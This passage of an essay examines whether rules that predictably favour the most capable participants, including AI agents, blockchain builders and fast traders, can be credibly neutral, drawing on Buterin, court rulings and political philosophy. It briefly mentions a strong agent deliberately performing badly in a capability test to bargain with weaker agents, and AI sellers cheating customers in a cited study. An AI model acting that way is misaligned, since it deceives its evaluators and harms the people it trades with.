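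A more radical change would replace haggling with a rule that, like Boston's, makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose the marketplace sets a bike's price at $50 before hearing from either side, and each agent can only accept or refuse. Skill at haggling no longer matters. But if the seller wants at least $55 and the buyer would pay $70, they miss a deal that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when each side knows only its own limit and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no rule can secure every beneficial trade unless it forces someone to accept a loss or an outsider pays a subsidy.

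*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two other proposals: a basic agent service for everyone, and certificates that let agents deal only with others of similar capability. A basic service would narrow the gap as long as richer users did not move further ahead. Certificates would require someone to test the agents, and a strong agent could gain by performing badly in the test in order to bargain with weak ones. The paper also notes that agents could reduce an existing inequality, the power online platforms have over their users.

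Developers have so far concentrated on how agents reach a resource, pay for it and prove their identity. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards for these steps, but none of them determines who gets the resource when many agents want it.

Rules that work well for people may also need to be tested again with AI agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines markets in which the seller, like a mechanic, knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Letting customers verify which service they received consistently improves these markets when the participants are people, but it did not consistently do so when they were AI agents. How often the AI sellers cheated depended largely on the goal the researchers had given them.

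## Whether a rule that predictably favours the most capable is credibly neutral

A slow trading firm, a miner with expensive electricity and a person selling a bike through a weak AI agent all face rules that name nobody. In each case, an informed observer could have predicted that someone else would do better. These rules fit the wording of Buterin's definition of credible neutrality because they don't discriminate for or against specific people. His reasons for wanting credible neutrality give less clear support for calling these rules neutral, since some of them depend on nobody knowing in advance who will win.

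### What the definition allows

Nearly every mechanism Buterin approves of rewards some ability. Patents favour people with well-equipped laboratories, and a filter based on popularity favours people who write popular posts. He attributes the success of private property to its credible neutrality, although it favours people who are good at trading. He observes that people who object when social media platforms suppress political views often don't mind when ride-sharing companies drop drivers with low ratings. Good drivers predictably do better under that rule, but he thinks the intuition that it is acceptable deserves to be taken seriously.

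If credible neutrality ruled out every foreseeable advantage, almost no rule would qualify, including the block reward, which Buterin uses as a model case. He objects to designers choosing the winners. An observer who can't see a designer's motives can at least check that the rule doesn't name specific participants.

*Credibly Neutral Tokens*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, takes a similar view, defining a neutral system as one in which no owner has, or ever had, a favourable position. Most tokens fail this test because their developers create the whole supply and assign it to themselves. If anyone could create tokens freely, people would do so without limit and drive down their value. The post therefore proposes that people earn new tokens through proof of work, with rewards that shrink over time, and describes the result as "totally credibly neutral".

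That verdict doesn't account for miners with better hardware. Shrinking rewards also favour people who start early. If the reward halved every year, the first year's miners would collect half of all the tokens ever issued, and only the developer is certain to know the launch date in advance. So a founder to whom the rules give no explicit privilege could still end up with an outsized share.

In a February 2026 post reproduced by the news site EtherWorld, Buterin described neutrality partly as the freedom to use Ethereum without agreeing with him about politics, which applications are worthwhile or whom it is safe to trust. According to EtherWorld, he also compared Ethereum to the internet protocols that deliver data regardless of its content. Neutrality between opinions is compatible with very unequal earnings, so these remarks fit the permissive reading but don't settle the question.

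The end of the 2020 essay is harder to reconcile with that reading. Buterin writes there that software-run marketplaces must not end up "giving power to a select few", whether those few are the operators or outsiders who capture the system. This requirement isn't part of his definition of credible neutrality and may be a separate aim. But if credible neutrality is a means to that aim, a rule that reliably gives control to three firms defeats that aim, even if the rule doesn't name them.

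### What the designer could foresee

Buterin's case for simple rules that rarely change depends on the designer being behind a veil of ignorance, unable to foresee who will benefit. Observers then have little need to judge the designer's character.

A designer who knows who will win under a rule can use the rule to favour that person without naming them. If she wants to enrich Bob, she can write "Bob gets 1000 coins", or she can find a task at which Bob is far better than anyone else and reward that. An honest designer might reward the same task because it is useful. Since both would write the same rule, people can't tell from reading it whether it was meant to favour Bob, and they have to judge the designer's motives.

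Anyone could test whether a rule predictably favours particular participants. Before the rule takes effect, informed outsiders write down the three participants they expect to gain most. A year later, someone works out what share of the gains those three received. If the share is small, the designer probably couldn't have targeted anyone either. If it is 90 percent, she could have favoured chosen participants nearly as effectively as by naming them in the rule, whether or not she meant to. A prediction market, in which people bet on future events, could supply the forecasts, and Buterin counts such markets among credibly neutral mechanisms.

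Bitcoin and Arbitrum would probably score very differently. When Bitcoin began, nobody could have named the companies that would later run its largest mining pools. Arbitrum's community knew much more, because Chaos Labs had warned that a small group might dominate Timeboost. By the time the DAO replaced Timeboost, voters could also consult a year of auction records showing who bid and how much.

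A defender of old rules could reply that not knowing who will win matters only when people adopt a rule. If nobody knew then, keeping the rule later is like keeping a promise. This is a reasonable defence of Bitcoin's reward, but not of a rule that a community adopts when the leading firms are already known, or copies from a network where they have already won. Even with an old rule, the people who decide each year to leave it alone know who benefits. Following Buterin's advice against frequent changes prevents designers from targeting their enemies, but it also protects whoever is already ahead.

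### A broad group with three members

Buterin can tolerate a privilege for the rich because a simple rule can't single out one rich person. That is plausible when there are many participants, but when there are only a few known firms, changing one number in the rule can be enough to favour one of them. Arbitrum's operator, for example, can favour the fastest firm by shortening the rounds, or the richest firm by lengthening them to give that firm time to outbid the others, without naming either.

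A rule that describes who wins still differs from one that names the winners. If only one bot can answer the theatre's ticket sale within a millisecond, the rules "tickets go to whoever answers first" and "tickets go to this bot" have the same result today. But if someone builds a faster bot tomorrow, it will win under the first rule and get nothing under the second. This difference helps other buyers only if somebody can actually build the faster bot.

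Counting the winners doesn't show whether a rule is credibly neutral. When three firms lead, rivals may still be able to overtake them or may be permanently shut out.

### Whether the losers accept the rule

Buterin wants a mechanism's fairness to be common knowledge, or "a widely shared notion of legitimacy", so that participants can count on one another to stay. Someone who loses every day for the same foreseeable reason may stop thinking the mechanism is fair, and others may start to expect her to leave.

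People can accept that a rule is impartial and still stop participating. A club chess player who loses to a grandmaster can agree that the rules are fair but might not pay to play him every week. The searcher who stopped bidding against Wintermute on Arbitrum complained about its capital, not about favouritism. Buterin asks only that a mechanism convince people that it makes a "basic effort to be fair", and someone who loses consistently could agree that it does. But he worries that people will leave, and a mechanism that meets this standard may still lose them.

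The winners may depend on the people who lose. In London, slower firms supplied most of the shares that others took in races, so the fast firms would have much less to win without them. On Ethereum, some users have already left the public mempool for private channels. Those channels favour established builders, so users who switch to escape one group's advantage add to the builders' advantage.

The Ethereum Foundation warns in general terms that a protocol may remain formally "pristine" while the capabilities people need move into centralised or opaque services. Someone who read only the protocol would see no loss of neutrality.

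Buterin would address a possible loss of trust by making it easier to leave. For example, a community could run an imperfectly neutral mechanism on a separate network built on top of the main one, which users could abandon together if it went wrong. This works less well for someone like a trader, who has to go where the other traders are and so may gain little from being free to leave alone.

### Whether the winning place stays open

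The best reply to all these objections is that no participant is guaranteed to keep winning. A designer who knows today's leaders may not know next year's, and losers have more reason to accept a contest they could win later.

The Ethereum Foundation's mandate relies on a similar idea. It says that no actor should be able to exclude valid use, including by gaining "durable, non-competitive control of any critical mechanisms". It lists block building among the roles where intermediaries can become chokepoints, and it commits the Foundation to keeping barriers to entry low. It also calls for a "zero option", a practical route without intermediaries, wherever one is possible. By this standard, a dominant builder is less of a problem if rivals can displace it and users can bypass it.

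Formal permission to enter a market is weak evidence that rivals can succeed in it. Better evidence would include how long leading firms keep their positions, how much market share newcomers gain and how soon, and how much money newcomers must lose before they break even.

Suppose three firms win 90 percent of the gains in a market, and each independently has a probability *r* of keeping its place from one year to the next. A firm stays at the top for 1/(1 − *r*) years on average. If *r* is 0.5, the average is two years, and the chance that all three are still there after five years is 0.5<sup>15</sup>, or about 1 in 33,000. If *r* is 0.95, the average is 20 years and the chance is 46 percent. A single year's concentration figures would be the same in both cases.

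Turnover at the top can also mislead when considered alone. A firm may stay on top because it is the best every year and keeps its margins thin for fear of rivals. If its profits stay high for years and nobody enters the market, a barrier to entry is the likelier explanation. The names at the top may also change because of takeovers, or because one owner uses several names.

The cases provide only a little of this evidence. GHASH.io lost its dominance in Bitcoin when its members moved to other pools, which suggests that a leading pool can lose its position quickly. The London data cover 43 trading days, too few to show whether the six leading firms kept their position. On Arbitrum, Kairos went from newcomer to winner of nearly every auction within days, but its main customers were the two firms that had led before, so its rise is not strong evidence of open entry.

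### When winning makes the next win easier

Open entry is a weaker defence if past success makes later success easier. A new Ethereum builder, for example, needs private transactions to win auctions, but it needs a record of winning to get them.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two builders are equally skilled, but one is established and the other has only 10 percent of the market. If the newcomer's share is *s*, let its share in the next period be

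*s*<sup>α</sup> / (*s*<sup>α</sup> + (1 − *s*)<sup>α</sup>)

The exponent α measures how strongly past success affects the next result.

| | Start | After one period | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| α = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| α = 2 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |

When α is below 1, the newcomer catches up with its equally skilled rival. When α is 1, both keep their starting shares, as validators do on average if they earn in proportion to their deposits and reinvest everything. When α is above 1, the newcomer disappears even though it is just as good. If quality multiplies *s*<sup>α</sup>, the newcomer would need nine times its rival's quality to keep its 10 percent when α is 2.

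Once an advantage compounds strongly enough, the rule stops rewarding the most capable and rewards whoever was ahead at the start. Anyone may still enter, but it is no longer true that anyone can win by being better. Concentration figures aren't enough to determine α. Measuring it would require following builders of similar quality that begin with different shares.

High fixed costs can also keep competitors out of a market. The Ethereum Foundation gives the example of services that combine many cryptographic proofs into one so that users can post them more cheaply. It expects a near-monopoly in this market because providing the service at all is expensive. It proposes building support for the function into the protocol so that users no longer depend on whichever provider dominates the market.

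Other rules let challengers replace earlier winners. Buterin mentions Harberger taxes, under which an owner declares a price for, say, a domain name, pays tax on that price and must sell to anyone who offers that price. An incumbent can't hold the name indefinitely without paying. The rule doesn't single anyone out, but it mainly helps challengers who have money.

A rule that predictably favours the most capable can therefore be credibly neutral, but not naming anyone isn't enough to make it so. It has a strong claim to neutrality if people adopted it before anyone knew who would win and if rivals can still displace the winners. On these grounds, Bitcoin's block reward has a better claim than Ethereum's builder market, where private transactions tend to go to builders that already have a large market share, which helps them keep winning.

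### A court case about what the rules were

Whether people accept a rule is hard to observe until somebody loses a lot of money. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from three traders' bots on Ethereum in roughly 12 seconds. The bots were built to sandwich other people's trades. The brothers lured them with trades, then replaced those with others that left the bots holding nearly worthless tokens.

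Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. In *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the U.S. Department of Justice presents their expertise as part of the offence, accusing them of using specialised skills to "tamper with and manipulate the protocols" on which millions of users rely.

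In a motion to dismiss the charges, which the law firm Steptoe has published, the brothers replied that the alleged victims had programmed their bots for sandwich trades. They also argued that the law had not given them fair notice that their conduct was a crime. In July 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case because it needed more facts to decide that point, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025).

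At the trial, the two sides disagreed about what the rules were. Prosecutors said that the brothers had deceived the traders by posing as an honest validator. According to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, the defence called this "nonsensical" because a validator is only code and can't pose as anything. The prosecution argued that ordinary standards of honesty applied on Ethereum as they do everywhere else. The defence described the brothers' actions as an aggressive but legitimate trade in a risky, unregulated market.

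Coin Center, which advocates for cryptocurrency users and developers, supported the defence in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory*. It argued that an "honest" validator is simply one that follows the protocol's mathematical rules. Ethereum had automatically penalised the brothers' validator for proposing two conflicting blocks, and Coin Center argued that participants expected no other sanction. It added that the brothers and the bots' owners were competing in the same contest.

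Coin Center also claimed that the community had accepted the result. Apart from the losing traders and the prosecutors, it knew of nobody who thought the brothers had broken Ethereum's rules. It contrasted this with the 2016 attack on The DAO, an early investment fund run by software, which split the community over whether to reverse the attacker's transactions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the attacker had exploited a flaw in the fund's software without breaking Ethereum's own rules, and the main network still undid the attacker's gains. People's willingness to accept a result seems to depend on who loses and how much, as well as on whether anyone broke the rules.

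Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jury couldn't agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). One juror said that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

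Prosecutors wanted a second trial, and the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing in March 2026 at which she asked whether Ethereum's automatic penalty operated like a rule. A defence lawyer answered that it was merely a "disincentive". The prosecutor argued that, according to its specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks. Its developers had also fixed the flaw within 24 hours, so they at least didn't regard the brothers' trade as normal competition.

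Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found prosecutors had not shown a material misrepresentation, which a fraud conviction requires. According to the same article, she said she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral". Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

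Written rules might have changed the result. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that Clarke distinguished the case from spoofing, in which traders on regulated markets place orders they intend to cancel. Those markets have rules against spoofing, whereas the documents at this trial described how software worked and did not bind anyone to a code of conduct. She also held that the traders' expectations about the system were not promises by the brothers.

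The case is modest evidence against the idea that everyone on Ethereum knew and accepted the same rules. The bots' owners had entered a contest in which the better bot wins, but they said at the trial that they would never have let their bots make the trades if they had known what would follow. Participants who disagree about what the rules are can hardly all know that everyone considers them fair. However, the jurors struggled with the law of fraud, not with whether Ethereum favours particular people, and the dispute centred on MEV-Boost, which is separate from the protocol. The case is better evidence of uncertainty over the rules than of resentment among participants who consistently lose.

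The acquittal suits people who want the code to be the whole rule. Coin Center had warned that validators would otherwise have to guess which unwritten norms a prosecutor might enforce, and credible neutrality is meant to avoid such discretion. However, if the code is the whole rule, it also rewards skill at finding its flaws.

BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* reports another of Clarke's remarks, that no trader who puts a transaction in the public mempool would agree to be the victim of a sandwich attack. She meant that the brothers had promised the bots' owners nothing by placing their bait. The remark also applies to Ann, who never agreed to let a bot profit from her order. By the same reasoning, Ann would probably find it hard to accuse the bot's owner of fraud, because the owner had promised her nothing either.

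## Whether neutrality about outcomes is a coherent aim

A ticket sale that rewards speed and a draw with one slip per verified person both treat the theatre's customers alike, but they send the tickets to different people. Someone who wants a rule to be neutral about outcomes therefore has to ask for something more than equal treatment. People have meant at least four things by it:

- Nobody writes a particular outcome into the rule or relies on one to justify it.
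- The rule treats the options alike, so that swapping their labels swaps the result.
- The rule helps or harms everyone equally.
- The results do not depend on anyone's capability.

Much of the theory is political philosophy about whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views about what makes a life worth living. Participants in a mechanism usually want the same thing and differ in how well they can get it, so arguments about states don't always apply to them.

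### Keeping outcomes out of the rule and its justification

Buterin's first rule bans writing specific outcomes into a mechanism, and anyone can check for them by reading it. It is harder to tell whether a specific outcome was among the reasons for adopting the mechanism. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) separates two requirements. Neutrality of aim forbids a state from adopting a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. Neutrality of justification forbids it from basing a policy on a judgement about how valuable such a conception is.

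Patten, drawing on the philosopher Richard Arneson, argues that these requirements are too easy to satisfy. For example, legislators who don't know whether the majority's religion is true might make it the official one because they expect citizens to obey a state associated with it. The state would plainly be taking sides, even though the legislators want an effective government and don't justify their decision by praising the religion.

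The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a stricter version, which also forbids the state from aiming to promote some conceptions of the good over others as a means to a neutral end. Monero's changes to its mining puzzle would fail this standard if we applied it to mechanisms. The developers wanted many people to be able to mine, which favours nobody in particular, but they pursued this by putting the owners of one kind of machine at a disadvantage.

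Officials' aims are often hidden, so some philosophers, according to the encyclopedia, apply the requirement to the reasons officials give in public. This suits credible neutrality, which depends on what people can see, but it also lets a dishonest designer meet the requirement by publishing a respectable reason.

A justification also needs premises. Buterin borrowed his veil of ignorance from John Rawls, whose imagined negotiators choose principles of justice without knowing their own conceptions of a good life. According to *Neutrality* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), the resulting justification does not presuppose that any such conception is true. Thomas Nagel objected that the set-up still assumes an individualistic ideal, in which the best life is spent following one's own path unhindered.

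Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, gives a harder case. For Rawls, a procedure is neutral if its justification appeals to no values, or only to values shared by everyone it affects. Rudisill imagines a believer who thinks that human good consists entirely of obeying God and can be achieved only if the whole population obeys. This believer sees no reason to accommodate people who live differently, so an argument that starts from the value of accommodating them cannot be neutral towards everyone.

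Patten accepts this limit. He thinks neutrality follows from other values that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Likewise, a blockchain's designers may refuse to favour any user because they want strangers to be able to rely on the network. Someone who would rather have a bank in charge can reject that goal, but the designers can still be neutral between the users.

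It is coherent to keep outcomes out of a rule and its justification, as long as nobody expects the justification to be free of values. But this does little for people with less capability. A theatre can defend selling tickets first come, first served because it is cheap to run, without intending to favour a bot that buys faster than people can.

### Treating the options alike

Voting theory has an exact version of neutrality between options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions. In the notation that Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, uses to present the result, voter *i* contributes *D<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for someone who prefers *x*, −1 for someone who prefers *y* and 0 for someone who is indifferent. The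 group's decision, *D*, takes the same three values, and 0 means a tie. The conditions are:

1. Every possible list of votes leads to exactly one value of *D*. A tie is allowed.
2. Voters count alike. If two of them swap votes, *D* stays the same. This is anonymity.
3. Options count alike. If every vote changes sign, *D* changes sign too. Voting theorists call this neutrality.
4. A tie is fragile. If *D* is 0 or 1 and one voter moves towards *x* while nobody else changes, *D* becomes 1.

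To prove this, suppose equal numbers of voters prefer *x* and *y*, and every vote then changes sign. By the third condition, *D* must change sign. But each option still has the same number of votes, and under the second condition only those numbers matter, so *D* must also stay the same. Only 0 stays the same when its sign changes, so *D* is 0 and the result is a tie.

Suppose *x* has five more supporters than *y*. If five of *x*'s supporters were indifferent instead, there would be a tie. By the fourth condition, *x* wins once one of them supports it again, and still wins when the other four do too. By the third condition, the same reasoning applies to *y*, so majority voting is the only possible rule.

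The first condition raises a difficulty, because a group often has to choose one option and cannot stop at a tie. Suppose Ann votes for a film, Ben votes for a play, and the rule picks the film. If Ann and Ben swap votes, a rule that treats voters alike has to pick the film again. But the swap also exchanges the film and the play in the list of votes, so a rule that treats options alike has to pick the play. The same argument applies if the rule first picks the play, so no rule that must pick one option here can treat both voters and options alike.

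The group can break the tie by giving Ann a casting vote, which favours a person, or by making the film the default, which favours an option. Tossing a coin gives both people and both options equal chances, but still only one person gets their way.

An odd number of voters prevents ties between two options if nobody abstains, but ties can still occur among three options. Suppose one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. If everyone renames X as Y, Y as Z and Z as X, the same three rankings reappear, held by different voters. A rule that treats voters alike must then choose the same winner as before, but treating options alike would require it to choose a different one, so no rule that always picks a single winner can do both. The same pattern of rankings prevents a network from agreeing on which transaction came first.

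Many groups deliberately favour one option, the status quo. If a change needs two thirds of the votes, 60 out of 100 voters can block it but cannot pass it. Buterin advises against changing a mechanism too often, and a community that enforces this advice through such a threshold also favours the status quo.

Neutrality between options also permits very one-sided results. Suppose 100 people vote every week on whether to watch a comedy or a drama, and 60 always prefer the comedy. Majority voting and drawing one ballot at random both treat the two genres alike, but majority voting produces 52 comedies a year, while weekly random draws produce about 31 comedies and 21 dramas on average.

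When a mechanism distributes goods to individuals, this kind of neutrality adds almost nothing to anonymity. The options are results such as "the bot gets all ten tickets" and "Ann gets all ten tickets", so relabelling the options amounts to relabelling the people, and the theatre's original sale is neutral in this sense.

### Helping and hindering equally

Equal effects come closest to what the word "neutral" suggests. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), defines neutrality between competitors as helping or hindering them to an equal degree. Raz criticized the doctrine that states should be neutral, but his definition shows how much the doctrine would require of them.

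Rawls distinguished neutrality of effect from neutrality of procedure and neutrality of aim. He hoped that institutions built on his theory would be neutral in aim, meaning nobody would design them to favour a particular doctrine. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because the basic institutions of even a just society are bound to influence which doctrines last and gain followers. He thought it futile to try to cancel that influence, or even to find out how far it extends.

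Patten similarly argues from two examples that liberals do not really accept a general duty to have equal effects. Where people are free to choose how to live, boring and unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive than they would be if the law kept people in them. A fair distribution of money makes life harder for those with expensive tastes. Few liberals think the people affected in either case are owed compensation.

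Even a designer who wanted equal effects would have to choose a baseline for comparing the results. Suppose the theatre replaces first come, first served with a draw among ten verified entrants, including the bot's owner, in which each can expect one ticket.

| Compared with | Effect on the bot's owner | Effect on each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old sale | 9 tickets fewer | 1 ticket more |
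| No sale at all | 1 ticket more | 1 ticket more |

The draw hurts the bot's owner compared with the old sale, but helps everyone equally compared with no sale. Raz's definition doesn't specify which comparison to use. The owner could say that people had come to expect the old sale, and the other customers could reply that the old sale was itself unfair.

Using the absence of any rule as the baseline is little help when the goods exist only because of the rule, as newly issued bitcoins do. Without the rule, every miner would get none, so by this baseline any unequal payment helps some miners more than others, including payment in proportion to computing power.

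The designer also has to choose a measure. For conceptions of the good, Patten takes two measures from Raz: how many followers a conception has and how easy it is to live by. One can change without the other. If a tax doubles the cost of a devoted group's rituals and nobody leaves, the number of followers stays the same but their way of life becomes harder. In a market, a designer might measure money, goods, chances of success or satisfaction. A rule can have equal effects on participants by one of these measures and very unequal effects by another.

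The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* report that defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, and that Steven Wall argued in 2001 that they do so too quickly. Rawls's objection is indeed weaker for a small mechanism than for a whole society, because the theatre can count its tickets but nobody can trace all of a constitution's effects on people's beliefs. For a mechanism, choosing the baseline and the measure is more difficult.

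### Results that do not depend on capability

A designer could drop the demand for equal effects and ask only that capability make no difference. Suppose a weaker participant can carry out any action in a set *A*. A stronger one can carry out all of these and some others, which together make up a larger set *B*. Let *s* stand for what everyone else does, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be how good the result of action *a* is for the person who takes it. If both participants value the results in the same way, then

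max<sub>*a* ∈ *B*</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*)

The stronger participant can always copy the weaker one's choice, so its best available result is at least as good as the weaker one's. If results are not to depend on capability, these two best results must be equal in every case, which means the stronger participant's extra actions must never improve its best result.

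In the theatre's first sale, *B* contains a request sent within a millisecond, which is worth ten tickets. *A* doesn't contain that request, and Ann's best action is worth none. In a draw with verified names, entering once is the best that either the bot's owner or Ann can do, so the two sides are equal.

The argument assumes that participants choose their best action. More options can hurt participants who choose badly, as when AI shopping assistants did worse with 100 search results than with three. *A* and *B* should therefore contain only plans that a participant can find. By that measure, Anthropic's smaller model had the smaller set, even though it could send any message that the larger model could.

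The argument also holds other people's behaviour fixed. If they react to someone's capability, having more of it can leave that person worse off. Suppose a desk is worth $70 to each of two buyers, but one can pay at most $40 and the other $60. A seller who knows this and makes each a take-it-or-leave-it offer will ask the first for $40 and the second for $60, so the second buyer pays $20 more because she has more money. A mechanism that made results fully independent of capability would have to prevent this too.

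A rule can keep extra actions from giving an advantage either by ignoring them, as a lottery does, or by making the best action one that everybody can take. Boston's current school assignment rule does the second for strategic skill. It is strategy-proof, so no family can do better than by listing schools in its true order of preference, and every family can do that.

This works only for the capability in question. A second-price auction also makes strategic skill useless, but someone who values a painting at $100 and has only $30 cannot bid $100, so money still matters.

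### One piano and three neighbours

Removing every advantage at once is hard. For example, a school is giving away an old piano, and three neighbours want it.

| | Hours a week they would play | Most they would bid | Time they take to reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | $50 | 3 hours |
| Ben | 2 | $400 | 1 hour |
| Cara | 4 | $100 | 1 minute |

If the school holds a second-price auction, Ben gets the piano and pays Cara's bid of $100. If it gives the piano to the first person who replies, Cara gets it. If it draws lots, each neighbour has a one in three chance. None of these rules mentions a particular neighbour, and each treats the three alike.

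The auction favours the neighbour with the most money to spend, and the race favours the one who replies fastest. The lottery rewards neither money nor speed, but it gives Ben, who would hardly play, the same chance as Ann, who would play every day. The lottery favours Ben and Cara compared with giving the piano to whoever would use it most.

The lottery is also neutral by only one measure. Everyone has the same chance of winning, but Ann can expect 3.3 hours of playing a week and Ben 0.7. To equalise the hours, the school would have to give Ben the best chance because he would play least:

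| Rule | Ann's expected hours | Ben's expected hours | Cara's expected hours | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lottery with equal chances | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Lottery with chances of 12%, 59% and 29% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

The last rule has equal effects, measured in hours and compared with having no piano. Few people would call it fair to Ann.

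The school might prefer to give the piano to whoever would play it most, but it first has to find out who that is. Suppose it asks the neighbours, charges nothing and cannot check their answers. If some answer gave a better chance of winning, everyone who wanted the piano would give it. A neighbour can therefore answer honestly without risking a lower chance only if the answer has no effect on that neighbour's own chance.

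To learn how much people want the piano, the school has to require them to give something up when they make a strong claim. It could charge money, which is easier for Ben, or make people queue overnight, which is easier for anyone who doesn't work in the morning. Whatever the school requires, some people will have more of it than others, for reasons unrelated to how much they would play.

When there are several things to distribute, people can give up a chance at one of them in place of a payment. Some pupils did this under Boston's old school assignment rule, but it was easier for families who understood how to rank schools strategically.

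When neighbours all want the same piano, a designer has to choose between learning who wants it most and ignoring how much each can pay or do to get it. Some decisions avoid this problem, such as putting a new school at the middle one of the residents' favourite sites along a street. That rule can use honest answers because the residents want different sites.

Independence from one named capability is therefore a coherent and sometimes achievable aim. Independence from every capability is also coherent, but to allocate a single object that everyone wants, the school would have to settle for something like a lottery and check who enters.

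### Fair treatment in place of equal results

Many philosophers who defend neutrality do not require equal results. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defended liberalism against the charge that it is biased towards individualistic ways of life. He distinguished consequential neutrality, which concerns a policy's effects, from justificatory neutrality, which concerns the reasons for it. On his account, liberals need only the justificatory kind. Free people will abandon some ways of life and take up others, and a state that respects their choices has to let that happen.

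This reply avoids the problem of equal effects but does not answer the example of the official religion. Patten therefore proposes a third conception, neutrality of treatment, under which the state is neutral when its policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. Neutrality of treatment depends on what the state puts in, whereas neutrality of effect depends on the results. A philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money treats them equally, even if one does much better than the other.

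Suppose a local authority lets any group book a sports field. Hundreds of residents play softball there, but the few who want to play cricket never find enough people for two teams. Patten thinks the authority has still treated the two sports neutrally. If neutrality required equal success, the authority would have to promote cricket until it caught up, or hold softball back.

By contrast, taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 15 percent and those a rival way of life needs at 25 percent would be unequal treatment, even if nobody changed their habits because of it. Cboe's proposed speed bump for its stock exchange resembles this tax because it would have delayed orders that take quotes while letting cancellations through immediately.

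Patten grants that neutrality of treatment is only one consideration among several, and that a good enough reason can override it. He also considers the objection that standing by while a bully beats up a weakling is an odd way of "not taking sides". He answers that people should take responsibility for their own conceptions of the good, provided they have a fair share of resources. The cricketers have no complaint because they freely prefer an unpopular sport.

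That answer is much weaker for differences in capability. Ann and the bot's owner both want tickets, and Ann's slower reactions are not a taste she chose. Patten's proviso about fair shares matters more here than his point about responsibility. Equal treatment also doesn't determine which rule to use. The piano auction accepts any bid, the race accepts any reply and the lottery accepts any entrant, so someone could defend any of the three as accommodating everyone equally.

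Arneson thinks neutrality cannot be defended (*Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy*, 2003). He gives the example of a state that receives a windfall and can subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. The subsidy does not seem to wrong anyone. Patten replies that even this subsidy might hurt people who love musicals, because if some of the audience moved to opera, tickets for musicals might cost more and the shows might get worse. He admits that the unfairness may be slight, and he would accept a modest subsidy, even at taxpayers' expense, for an art form that would otherwise vanish.

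Arneson's criticism challenges anyone who treats neutrality as valuable in itself to say who is worse off without it. It doesn't show that a ticket sale should favour particular buyers, because the dispute is about whether a state may act on judgements about what is worthwhile.

### When a procedure makes its results fair

Rawls offers a different reason to accept unequal results. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a fair result. When people divide a cake, they know in advance that equal shares are fair, and they can secure them by having the person who cuts take the last piece. A criminal trial also has a correct result, the conviction of the guilty and nobody else, but no procedure reaches it every time. Gambling has no correct result apart from the procedure. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution results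 is fair.

Rawls calls this last case pure procedural justice. It resembles Buterin's hope that results will emerge from what participants do. Nobody can say before a ticket sale who ought to get the tickets, so the theatre might argue that any result of its rule is fair.

The argument depends on the conditions under which people take part. Rawls's gamblers make fair bets, on which nobody can expect to gain or lose on average. A race against the bot is not a fair bet, because the bot can expect to get ten tickets and everyone else none. The six fastest firms on the London Stock Exchange come closer to making fair bets when they race one another, since chance often decides which of them wins, but a slower firm in the same race can expect to lose on average.

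In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sets demanding background conditions for society as a whole, including fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have similar prospects, whatever class they were born into. Only when such conditions hold does he call the resulting distribution of income and wealth, even if unequal, "just whatever it is". Designers who cite him in support of a mechanism therefore have to show that participants came to it on fair terms, which they cannot do from the text of the mechanism alone.

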